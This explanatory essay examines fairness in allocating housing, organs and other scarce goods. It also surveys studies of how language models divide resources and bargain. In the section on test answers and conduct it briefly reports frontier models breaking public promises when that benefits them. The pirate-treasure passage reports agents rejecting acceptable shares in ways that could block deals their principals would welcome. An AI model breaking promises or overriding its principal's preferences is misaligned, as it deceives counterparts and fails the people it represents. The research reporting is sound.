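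Studying how goods are already allocated can reveal reasons that an economic objective leaves out. Transplant systems commonly give organs to the sickest patients, although transplanting people earlier in their illness might save more life overall. Das explains that favoring earlier transplants would leave people feeling that society might abandon them when they become very ill, which many consider harmful in itself. A designer who looked only at the total amount of life saved would overlook this harm and treat the current practice as a mistake to correct.

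One objection to training AI on existing practice is that the practice may be unjust. In Seattle in the 1960s, a committee that became known as the "God committee" decided which kidney patients would receive dialysis, then very scarce. It relied heavily on its members' ideas of social worth, which favoured the better off. Software trained on its decisions would have learned the same preferences. Das cites this case as a warning, and adds that decisions which each seem just locally can together seriously disadvantage one group.

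Practice therefore seems more useful as a list of considerations than as a model to copy. A designer can ask whether the institution could defend each principle to the people it disadvantages. For example, a hospital can tell a healthier patient that it doesn't abandon the sickest, but the Seattle committee could hardly have told a poor patient that richer people were worth more.

### One place and two households

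A city has one place in supported housing and two households that want it. The table gives each household's risk of returning to homelessness within a year.

| Household | Risk without the place | Risk with the place | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Y | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Suppose households X and Y both need the one available housing place. The place would cut X's probability of returning to homelessness from 0.6 to 0.2, and Y's from 0.8 to 0.6. If X gets it, the expected number of households that return to homelessness is 0.2 + 0.8, or 1.0. If Y gets it, the number is 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.2. An AI that allocates by expected benefit would therefore choose X, while one that allocates by need would choose Y, because Y is more likely to return to homelessness without the place.

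Defenders of the benefit rule can point out that across a hundred such pairs, choosing by need would leave twenty more households homeless. Those households would be just as homeless as the others, even though they seemed safer at the start. Das also describes research in which prioritizing the largest gains often sacrificed less total benefit than prioritizing the most vulnerable people. This may partly explain why people accept triage in emergencies.

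Defenders of the need rule answer that Y has the stronger claim because its situation is worse. Under the benefit rule, Y would also lose to every later household like X and might never be housed. They can add that need is easier to estimate, because the city can observe what happens to households it doesn't house. To estimate benefit, the city has to compare how the same household would fare with and without the place, and it must predict one of those outcomes because it only observes the other.

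Whether giving extra weight to the worse off changes the choice depends on how much extra weight they get. Suppose a household's welfare is its chance of staying housed. The chances are 0.8 and 0.2 if X gets the place, and 0.4 and 0.4 if Y does. Both pairs multiply to 0.16, so the two options tie under the Nash product. X gets the place under rules with α below 1, and Y gets it under rules with α above 1.

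But a chance of staying housed is a strange measure of welfare. If what matters is whether a household ends up with a home, one that becomes homeless is equally badly off whether its risk was 60% or 80%. Giving extra weight to the worse off is then no reason to prefer Y. There would have to be another reason, such as that Y's members are seriously ill or that a very poor chance is itself a ground for complaint. A need score is therefore easier to justify if it measures how badly someone's life is going than if it measures only the probability of a single bad event.

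If the place removed the risk of homelessness entirely, X would gain 60 points and Y 80, so the household in greater need would also benefit more. Many allocators assume that greater need means greater benefit, often without testing it.

### When spending stood in for illness

Before software can allocate a good by need or expected benefit, its designers have to choose which outcome it predicts and which recorded fact, called the label, stands in for that outcome. They also have to weight different outcomes, decide how to treat people with incomplete records, and set a cut-off. Each of these choices can change who gets the good.

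The best-known failure came from treating predicted medical spending as a measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that did this, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. Since that is hard to estimate, they assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs.

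The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The software didn't use race, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending averaged $1,801 a year less for Black patients. Poverty can make it harder to get to a doctor, and discrimination or distrust can reduce the care people receive. Because the score was based on predicted spending, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

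Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above this cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the software was trying to predict, so no real predictor could match it. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total spending, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses.

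The spending model was better at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the illness model. A hospital that only wanted to control costs could defend the spending label, but the programme's stated purpose was to help people with complex health needs. Better predictions of spending would not have corrected this mismatch. But when the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined illness with spending, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

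Doctors hardly corrected the problem. They saw information from patients' records and could consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile of scores. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Ranking people for housing in Allegheny County

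Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model to rank homeless people for housing since August 2020. The county Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023) says that places should go to people who are "at highest need and would benefit from it the most", but the model estimates only need. The county trains it on people who didn't get housing, so its scores represent the risk someone faces without housing. That risk is 60% for X and 80% for Y.

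The Allegheny County Department of Human Services assumes that the households at greatest risk also have the most to gain from housing. Its *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that the department's housing programmes "effectively eliminate" the risk of future homelessness. If so, the assumption holds for homelessness, but the score also covers other outcomes, which housing may do less to prevent.

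The original version of the county's tool for allocating housing predicted whether a person would, in the following twelve months, stay in a psychiatric hospital, visit an emergency room four or more times, or be booked into the county jail. It didn't predict homelessness. A common measure of such predictions is the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. For homelessness it was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The county added homelessness as a fourth outcome in 2025, after using the original version for five years, and the figure rose to 0.68.

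The twelve-month limit is also a value choice. If a child lost schooling after two years in temporary rooms, that loss would not affect this score. Card and Smith say that reasonable people may disagree about how much weight to give the distant future.

A person can now get up to 15 points for risk of homelessness and up to 5 for each of the other three outcomes, so homelessness contributes half the score. Someone at the highest risk of homelessness but low risk of the other outcomes therefore scores the same as someone at low risk of homelessness but the highest risk of jail, repeated emergencies and a psychiatric stay. Officials or the public might reasonably prefer other weights, and the data can't show which are right.

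The update moved places from women to men. The department reports that women's share of the top scores among single adults fell from 30% to 23%, and that the share of high-scoring families headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. It attributes this to men's higher risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women in the data became homeless within a year. But the data count people as homeless only if they stay in a shelter or have contact with street outreach, which leaves out a woman who sleeps on a friend's sofa or stays with a violent partner because she has nowhere else to go. If women do this more often than men, the score understates their need, much as spending understated the illness of Black patients.

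Some measures of fairness would conflict even if the label were perfect. If men really are at greater risk, ranking everyone by risk gives men more places per applicant, but giving men and women the same chance of a place means passing over some people at higher risk. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) argues that such conflicts are inherent in allocating scarce resources.

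The county has to treat people differently when it knows little about them. It has no data on hospital use by people outside Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, so it trained the two health predictions only on Medicaid enrollees. Newcomers and people fleeing domestic violence may also have few local records, which can make them look low-risk. Caseworkers give them a short survey, and the county uses the score from the survey or the one from the records, whichever is higher. This seems sensible, because a lack of records doesn't show that someone is doing well.

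The survey still affected who got help. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examines 6,542 assessments of single adults between 2018 and March 2022. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the researchers, had led the development of the model, which replaced a questionnaire that tended to give white people higher scores than Black people.

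| Measure | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in a housing programme, before the model | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled in a housing programme, after the model | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Took the survey, after the model | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled, among those who took the survey | 15.4% | 30.0% |

Enrolment rose for both Black and white clients, but the gap between them didn't close. Among people the county ranked by the model's score, the two groups enrolled at similar rates. White clients took the survey about twice as often, partly because the county had less data on them, and were about twice as likely to enrol after taking it. Cheng and colleagues caution that fewer than 400 people took the survey. The groups also differed in other conditions for housing, such as chronic homelessness, and the pandemic began during the study. The results describe the 2020 version, so the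 effect of the 2025 update on who moves in is still unclear.

The cut-off score for housing mostly reflects how few places there are. Single adults usually need the top score of 10, while families usually need at least 7. Of the people who score 10, 58% become homeless again within a year if they are not housed, compared with 32% of everyone assessed. But people who score 10 make up only 16% of all those who become homeless again. The other 84% have lower scores, and a city can easily overlook them if it reports only how accurately it picks the people at the top.

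The county also used the model to find people at low risk. Allegheny County's *The 500 in 500 Initiative* (2026) describes a campaign, begun in June 2024, to house people who stayed in shelters mainly because they couldn't find or afford a flat. Programmes that ranked people by vulnerability had passed them over. By October 2025 the campaign had housed 244 adults and 102 families. About 95% of the adults and 98% of the families had not returned to homeless services by early November.

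Those results don't show how much difference the flats made, because there was no comparison group, some tenants had moved in only recently, and the county had chosen people who were likely to do well. Still, the campaign suggests a way to reduce the conflict between X and Y. If X needs only an affordable flat and Y needs a flat with a nurse and a caseworker, the city can offer them different kinds of housing instead of treating every place as the same, though it may still have too little of both.

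### A single score for lungs

The United States allocates donor lungs by an explicit mixture of need, benefit and other principles. Since March 2023, the national transplant network, OPTN, has ranked patients by a composite score of up to 100 points, calculated with a public formula that includes statistical predictions of survival.

| Part of the score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Urgency, from predicted survival over one year without a transplant | 25 |
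| Predicted survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, height and antibodies that make a match hard to find | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |

Giving equal weight to need and to the outcome after treatment can produce a ranking by benefit. Household X has a 60% risk of homelessness without the place and an 80% chance of staying housed with it, which add up to 140. Y's figures, 80% and 40%, add up to 120. The difference of 20 matches the difference between their gains, which are 40 percentage points for X and 20 for Y. If need counted double, X and Y would tie at 200, and with any greater weight on need Y would come first. The lung score only approximates a ranking by benefit, because it measures survival over one year in one part and five years in the other. The previous American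 lung score gave urgency double weight.

Developers tested the weights before they affected any patient's place on the waiting list. The lung specialist Valapour and colleagues compared six versions of the score in simulations, using data on patients waiting in 2018 and 2019. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) gives a projection that deaths within a year on the waiting list would fall from 435 to 260.

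The actual results so far point in the same direction. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that transplants rose in the first year from 281 to 327 for every 100 years that patients collectively spent waiting. Removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17 on the same measure. About a third of the early transplants went to patients in the most urgent category, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. These are before-and-after comparisons, so an increase in donated lungs could account for part of the improvement.

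OPTN also had to correct the formula after six months, changing the points for blood type to improve access for patients with type O. Doctors can request an exception when they think a score misrepresents a patient, and OPTN (2024) reports that the number of patients with such a request rose from 169 to 307. Monthly requests fell and then levelled off after the change. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews the early evidence and finds more transplants and fewer deaths on the list, but describes persistent inequities from biology, geography and transplant centres' practices. Because the weights are public, patients and doctors can at least see which part of the score to challenge.

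### When illness lowers the expected benefit

Maximising benefit can count against people because they are already ill, disabled or old. This can happen in several ways, and some are easier to defend than others.

Allocating by expected benefit is hardest to defend when a treatment works equally well for all patients but the allocator puts a lower value on some patients' lives. Health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by a number from 0 to 1 for its quality. Suppose a transplant would give each of two patients ten more years, and one of them uses a wheelchair. If the allocator rates her years at 0.8 and the other patient's at 1, she gains 8 quality-adjusted years and the other patient gains 10, so she comes second. The philosopher John Harris objected that this makes people suffer twice, first from the disability and then from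 the lower priority it brings.

In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing public health care, partly because it valued disabled people's lives less than other people's. The plan used surveys in which members of the public rated life with various disabilities, but disabled people often rate their own lives higher than others imagine. When the good at stake is survival, an allocator should count ten years of a disabled patient's life as ten full years, because she has as much to lose as a patient without a disability.

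Giving a patient lower priority is easier to defend when an illness makes the treatment less likely to work. If one patient has an 80% chance of being saved by a ventilator and another has a 10% chance, ignoring the difference would lead to more deaths, and the second patient has a weak claim to a machine that probably won't help her. But the estimate may be wrong in a way that repeats past neglect. If doctors used to withhold a treatment from people with a certain disability, the records will contain few such people who survived because of the treatment. Das warns that models are less valid for groups that rarely received a service, whether because of bias or for other reasons.

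Expected benefit also depends on what the institution offers. Household Y might do badly because the flat is up three flights of stairs and one of its members has heart disease. A model trained on past placements would treat Y as a household that gains little from housing. Before an allocator ranks a disabled person lower, someone should check whether a lift, an interpreter or a support worker would remove the difference in expected benefit.

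Age raises another problem, because younger patients usually have more years to gain. The kidney rules that the United States adopted in 2014 give the 20% of patients expected to survive longest the first offer of the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest. Patients' survival is predicted from their age, diabetes, time on dialysis and earlier transplants. One defence of favouring the young is that a patient of 25 has had far fewer years of life than a patient of 70. On this view, the younger patient is worse off over a whole life, so giving her priority is a way of helping the worst off first.

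That argument doesn't apply to a 30-year-old with diabetes. She has had no more years than other people her age and can expect fewer, so she is worse off over her whole life. Yet the prediction of survival moves her down the list, as it does the patient of 70. An allocator that uses expected survival to favour the young will also penalise young people who are chronically ill. The lung score partly separates age from expected survival. It gives children points directly, and it counts survival only over the first five years, so someone who may live for decades after a transplant gets little advantage over someone likely to live for eight years. A designer who wants to favour the young should say so and give age its own points, which patients and the public can then dispute.

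## How current language models divide resources

Someone who gives a language model forty housing applications and asks it to be fair leaves the model to weigh factors such as age, which the designer of a points system would weight explicitly. To study how models divide resources, researchers have given them small allocation problems, often ones that people have also answered.

### Three items and five units of money

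*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to human participants in 2007. Each problem lists a few people, three to six goods and the value each person puts on each good, and some add a sum of money. The task is to find the fairest allocation, which may leave goods unassigned. Each model received each problem 100 times. Their developers have since replaced all four models.

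One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets A, person 2 gets B and person 3 gets C, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. Giving the money to person 2 brings all three to 45, and 55.1% of the human participants proposed this. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did. Giving the money instead to person 3, who would otherwise envy person 1's item, makes the allocation envy-free. This was proposed by 12.7% of the human participants and, among the models, only by Gemini, in 4% of its answers. Giving person 3 both A and C produces the highest total value but leaves person 1 with nothing except perhaps the money.

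GPT-4o and Claude did much better when they only had to choose an allocation rather than propose one. In another problem, 32.6% of people proposed the one division that gave everyone equal value, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts. When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of allocations for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude each picked the equal one more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever picked equal divisions.

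Part of GPT-4o's trouble therefore seems to have been finding the equal division. The models' explanations described handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which rarely produces an equal division. A designer could have an ordinary program list the possible allocations and let the model choose among them. But the menus tested held only four or five options, mostly ones that people had favoured, so most of the bad allocations had already been left out.

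### What a model does when told to be fair

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested three models of the same generation on randomly generated problems, typically with five people and fifteen goods. When the prompt asked for a fair allocation, the models reached 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value. They did far worse at avoiding envy. On average, the person with the most reason for envy valued their own share at only about 35% of the other person's with GPT-4o and Claude, and 17% with Gemini, even when one item in the other person's share was ignored.

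An algorithm that maximises the Nash product always produced divisions that were envy-free up to one good, and still reached 86% of the highest total value. The models' totals were six to eight percentage points higher than the algorithm's, but their divisions left some people with very little. A designer who asked the models to divide resources "fairly" got something close to maximising the utilitarian sum (an α near zero), which rewards people who exaggerate their need.

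The models Hosseini and Khanna tested returned envy-free allocations fairly often. The number of goods probably explains why this seems to conflict with other findings. With three people and three goods, giving each good to someone who values it highly often gives everyone a favourite. With fifteen goods, the same method can give most of them to one or two people.

Calling the goods heirlooms or machines made little difference to how the models divided them. Cookson and colleagues found that the best way to get a model to apply a particular standard of fairness was to state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fair", though Claude still tended to favour the largest total benefit. A designer who can write the objective down could usually give it to a conventional algorithm, which won't depart from it. The language model is more useful for an earlier step, turning forty written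 applications into figures the algorithm can use.

### Judging a share one has been given

An allocator divides resources among others, while a representative agent more often decides whether an offer is good enough for its principal. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested the second kind of judgment. In each case, four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the participant plays one of them. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant and their share is worth $73. The share is proportional because it is worth more than a quarter of the total, which is $59. The 150 human participants each judged ten cases. The researchers gave every model the same cases in the same order, for about 1,500 answers per model.

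In one of the five conditions, participants saw only their own items, and in the other four they saw everyone's. Two conditions also showed how the other pirates valued the shares. Participants were asked either whether their share was acceptable or whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. Keeping the share counted as judging it fair.

The table shows how often each model's answer matched that of the person who saw the same case. It also shows how often people and models accepted a share that was proportional or passed one of two weaker tests.

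| | Matched the person's answer | Accepted, seeing only own items | Accepted, seeing all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 80% | 86% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 36% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 77% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 33% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 34% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 4% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 33% | 14% |

Agreement of 55% is poor, because a coin toss would match a yes-or-no answer half the time. No model could have reached 100%, since people disagreed about the same cases. Agreement didn't rise with capability. Phi-4-14B, one of the smallest models, agreed with people most, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, did worse.

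Most models were stricter than people. Across the study, people accepted about half of the shares that passed only a weaker test, such as envy-freeness up to one good, while the advanced reasoning models accepted almost none. The exception was shares in envy-free allocations, which models were more willing than people to accept.

A strict agent can leave its principal worse off. Suppose a pirate's agent turns down a share worth $55 because a quarter would be $59, and the talks then collapse. The pirate might have been happy with the $55. Han and colleagues point out that an exactly fair division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist, so an agent that insists on one can block deals that would help everybody.

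When a swap would leave both pirates better off, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. But a substantial share of people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. An agent bargaining for someone else is right not to make such swaps, because the treasure isn't the agent's to give away. Not making them is also weak evidence that a model is selfish, because the model was playing a pirate who wanted the treasure and had no use for it itself.

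Han and colleagues also used another model to label the written reasoning of three of the models. When the models were shown only their own items, they mostly checked whether their share was worth a quarter of the total. When the question was about swapping, they mostly reasoned about their own payoff, unless the allocation was envy-free. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but designers should expect models to apply different standards to "Is this offer acceptable?" and "Would you rather have another?"

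### Giving up a share of one's own

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with another who has no say. People give away about 28% on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight mostly small or older models as the dictator and found that most usually split the money equally. Versions of Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen kept more than the others did.

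A model can't spend the $10 it keeps, so it loses nothing by giving the money away, and these results may be weak evidence of how an agent would treat its owner's money. They do show that giving changes easily. Several models became more generous under a longer system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user writes anything. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness increased giving in models that reason before answering. That response is human-like, but a shop wouldn't want its agent to give larger discounts after a sad conversation.

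Games with several players can test whether a model will give something up for the group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and could put them into a pool, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. If all seven used the same pool, contributors got back about 0.23 tokens for each one they put in. In the human experiment on which the study was based, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 and GPT-4o 13.7, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4.

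The researchers concluded that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. In a later study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in comparable one-off games. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

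The comparison isn't quite even, because the frontier models played only opponents with fixed strategies, usually once each, whereas the smaller models also played one another. But the difference in opponents can't explain the whole gap, because after the other player had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the clearest test of whether a player will give something up, because nobody can retaliate afterward. In Affonso's main version, which has ten rounds, a player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, so a test that stopped after nine rounds would have been misleading.

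Models that cooperated more in these games didn't tend to ask for less in bargaining, so generosity doesn't seem to be a single trait that a designer can measure in one setting and expect in others. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies agents that lose nothing by helping others, which removes self-interest from the test, and finds that they still sometimes fail to help.

### Like cases

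People can reasonably disagree about whether a model should accept $55 or how large α should be, but it is much harder to defend a model that treats two cases differently when they are alike in everything that matters. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", though no theory of fair division makes the name relevant. Hosseini and Khanna found that changing the order of the people or goods changed the models' allocations, so an applicant's chance of getting the flat could depend on where a clerk listed her.

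A lottery also treats like cases differently, but it gives equally strong claims the same chance. When a model is sensitive to order, an applicant's chances depend on where they happen to appear in the list. If the city can't remove that sensitivity, it could at least shuffle the list, so that every applicant is equally likely to get a favorable place.

Some changes of wording are relevant, though. People in the pirate study judged their share acceptable 73% of the time, but kept it only 31% of the time when they could swap. These answers are consistent, because a share can be acceptable even when another is better. Most models shifted in the same direction. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" also made models approve fewer shares. This case is harder to judge, because the words differ in meaning but a company might use either on a form without intending to change its policy.

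The most serious inconsistencies concern people's identities. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had models choose between two candidates, then swapped the candidates' gender and ethnicity. If the choice changes, something other than the candidates' circumstances must have influenced it. The Manhattan Institute, the think tank that published the study, says in its press release, *New Report* (2026), that demographic details can affect choices about promotions, evictions and other serious matters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models used in hiring can recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects.

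Bias can also come from an attempt to help. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models decided which academics should receive scholarly resources, and some used a person's country as a sign of economic need. This has some basis when a model has no other information, but it puts a well-funded professor in a poor country ahead of a struggling student in a rich one. The direction of the bias depended on the model. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of prompts because selecting by nationality would be discriminatory, yet it chose by nationality in the vast majority of the others. That is inconsistent, whether or not nationality is a fair criterion. An institution that cares about need should ask applicants about it and hide their country from the model.

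An allocator must be consistent to be fair, but consistency isn't enough. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, the Claude model split the money almost equally under nearly every wording. An allocator that always split money almost equally between two creditors, one owed 20 and the other 60, would be consistent but unfair.

### Whether models should agree with people

Han and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement between models and people by training two models on people's answers. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptable shares, but mostly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The training data came from only 150 people, all from one benchmark whose participants were mainly in the United States and Canada, so larger datasets might work better.

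Even with more data, a model could still misrepresent many people. If 60% of people would accept a share and 40% would refuse it, a model that always accepts misrepresents the 40%. An agent that represents someone should act on that person's preferences rather than the average person's, so a pirate who would take $55 needs an agent that behaves differently from the agent of a pirate who would hold out for $59.

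It is also unclear which human judgments a model should copy. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how appropriate various decisions were in games about dividing money. The decisions came either from a person or from a language model acting for one. People rated the same offers as less appropriate when they came from the model, and rated rejecting an offer as more appropriate when the model had made it. The shift was modest, since the most common rating stayed the same. Even so, a model that divided money exactly as people do could fall short of what people expect from a machine.

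Agreeing with people doesn't make a model's division fair. A model that agreed with Seattle's dialysis committee would have been as unfair as the committee. The pirate cases avoid this problem only by leaving out need, merit and past disadvantage, which are most of what a housing office has to weigh.

Human judgments are still useful for spotting possible problems with a model. Models and people agreed most when a share was very small or very large, which is also where people agreed most with one another. If a model approves a division that nearly everyone rejects, the designer should find out why before using the model. When people are split over a division, a match between the model's answer and human judgments is little evidence that the model is right.

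### From test answers to conduct

An agent's answers in a test may not predict what it does in actual use. GPT-4o usually picked the equal division from a menu but almost never produced one itself, so testing it only with the menu would have badly misled a designer. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises when doing so benefits them. An agent's statement that it will share is therefore poor evidence that it will.

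The tests also leave out pressure from other people. Nobody pleads with the model in the pirate cases, and most models never gave anything up. Customers could talk for as long as they liked to the AI agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's office, and it gave away a tungsten cube. The models and tasks differed between the tests and the shop, but a test meant to predict a shop agent's generosity should include customers who ask for discounts.

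Results for one version of a model also don't carry over reliably to the next. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8% to 57% over several versions of Google's Flash models. A company that upgraded its purchasing agent could change how it treats suppliers without anyone deciding to. Before the city moves its housing software to a new model, it should run old applications through both the current model and the new one, with the names swapped and the order shuffled, and check whether the same people get the flats.

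## Who may choose the rule an AI allocates by

If the city runs old applications through a new model and different people get the flats, somebody has to decide which result to keep. Even if a councillor is certain, and right, that flats should go to the households in greatest need, she may not have the authority to make the software allocate them that way.

### Correct rules and legitimate rules

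A rule is correct if it divides things as they ought to be divided, and legitimate if the people entitled to choose it did so properly. Legitimacy gives even people who think the rule is mistaken a reason to go along with it. Suppose the council votes six to five to rank applicants by need, but the housing manager is convinced that it should rank them by expected benefit. She can argue for another vote, or resign. If she quietly changes the software, she wrongs the family that would have got the flat, even if her rule is better, because she had no right to make that decision.

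The choice of rule needs legitimacy because people who have thought hard about fairness still disagree. No theory determines the value of α, and nothing in Allegheny County's data shows that homelessness should make up half of its housing score. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued in 1997 that health insurers face the same problem, since people can't agree on principles for rationing care and so need a process they can accept as fair.

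Kasy reaches a similar conclusion from how AI works. An AI system maximises a single measurable objective, while people have many conflicting ones, so almost anything the system does creates winners and losers. He therefore argues for democratic control of the objective, through public debate and binding decisions at many levels of society. But these premises show only that someone must weigh one person's gain against another's loss. To conclude that the public should do it, we also need the premise that people who must live under a binding decision are owed a say in it. Most democrats accept this premise for laws, and it is hard to see why having a program apply the laws would change that.

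Even a proper vote can't legitimise every rule, though. If the council voted to refuse flats to members of one ethnic group, the people refused would have no reason to accept the decision. Neither did the patients whom Seattle's dialysis committee passed over for lacking social worth. A vote can legitimately choose only among rules that the council could defend to the people those rules disadvantage. The council would still have many options, including need, expected benefit, waiting time and a lottery among close cases.

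### Five possible choosers

The developer knows best what its model can do, and a good default protects people whose housing office never considered which rule to use. But one company's moral views could then decide who gets a flat in hundreds of cities whose residents can't vote the company out. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023) argue that developers shouldn't simply build in the values they prefer, given how deeply these systems affect people.

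Even well-meaning developers can choose a bad rule. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) imagines researchers designing an algorithm for a food bank, with the aim of giving the most food to the most people. Their first version gives everyone the smallest possible amount except the last person in the queue, who gets the rest. With 100 kilograms of food, 50 people and a minimum of 1 kilogram, 49 people would get 1 kilogram each and the last would get 51. This fully meets the researchers' aim as they defined it, because everybody is fed and no food is left over, but anyone in the queue could have told them what was wrong with it.

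Philosophers who follow Rawls disagree about whether his principles of justice apply to companies. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some apply the principles only to institutions that can legally coerce people, while others decide by how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. On the second view, a company whose model ranks tenants across a country might have to meet the same standards as a housing ministry. That would limit the allocation rules the company could build into its model, but it wouldn't give the company a ministry's authority to choose them.

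The operator, here the housing office, knows its flats and applicants, and it answers to the council. But it has interests of its own. An office judged by how many tenancies last has a reason to prefer tenants who would have coped anyway.

The user is the caseworker who types in the request. She may have met the family and know things that the records leave out. But if each caseworker chose the rule, an applicant's chances would depend on which caseworker handled the file. Users have a much better claim to choose when the agent represents them, as the bicycle seller's agent does, because they are deciding how generous to be with their own money.

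The people affected have to live with the result, and they often know most about their own needs. But each of the forty applicants has a reason to favour whichever rule would give her the flat. The rule also affects taxpayers and the families who will need a flat next year but aren't on the list yet.

A legislature can bind people who disagree, and voters can remove its members. But it usually writes laws in general terms such as "greatest need", which leaves someone else to choose the label, the time limit and the weights. Politicians also lose few votes by neglecting people who are homeless.

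Dividing the choice among these parties would answer most of these objections. The council could set the aim and the rights that no score may override. The housing office could then work with applicants and tenants to turn the aim into weights, and caseworkers could correct facts but not change the weights. The developer would make the rule easy to set and refuse plainly unjust rules, such as one that excludes an ethnic group. If an office asks only for a "fair" division, the model should prompt the office to define the term.

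### A redistribution rule that won votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had an AI search for a rule that people would vote for, instead of choosing a standard of fairness themselves. Their game has four players. In each round, one player has 10 coins and the other three have a smaller, equal amount, although in some games all four have 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a pool, which grows by 60%, and a rule then divides the pool among the players.

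Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The richer player puts in 5 and the others put in everything they have, so the pool grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three familiar rules would divide it.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5 |

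The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote as people had in earlier games. A learning system tested rules on these virtual players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again. A rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

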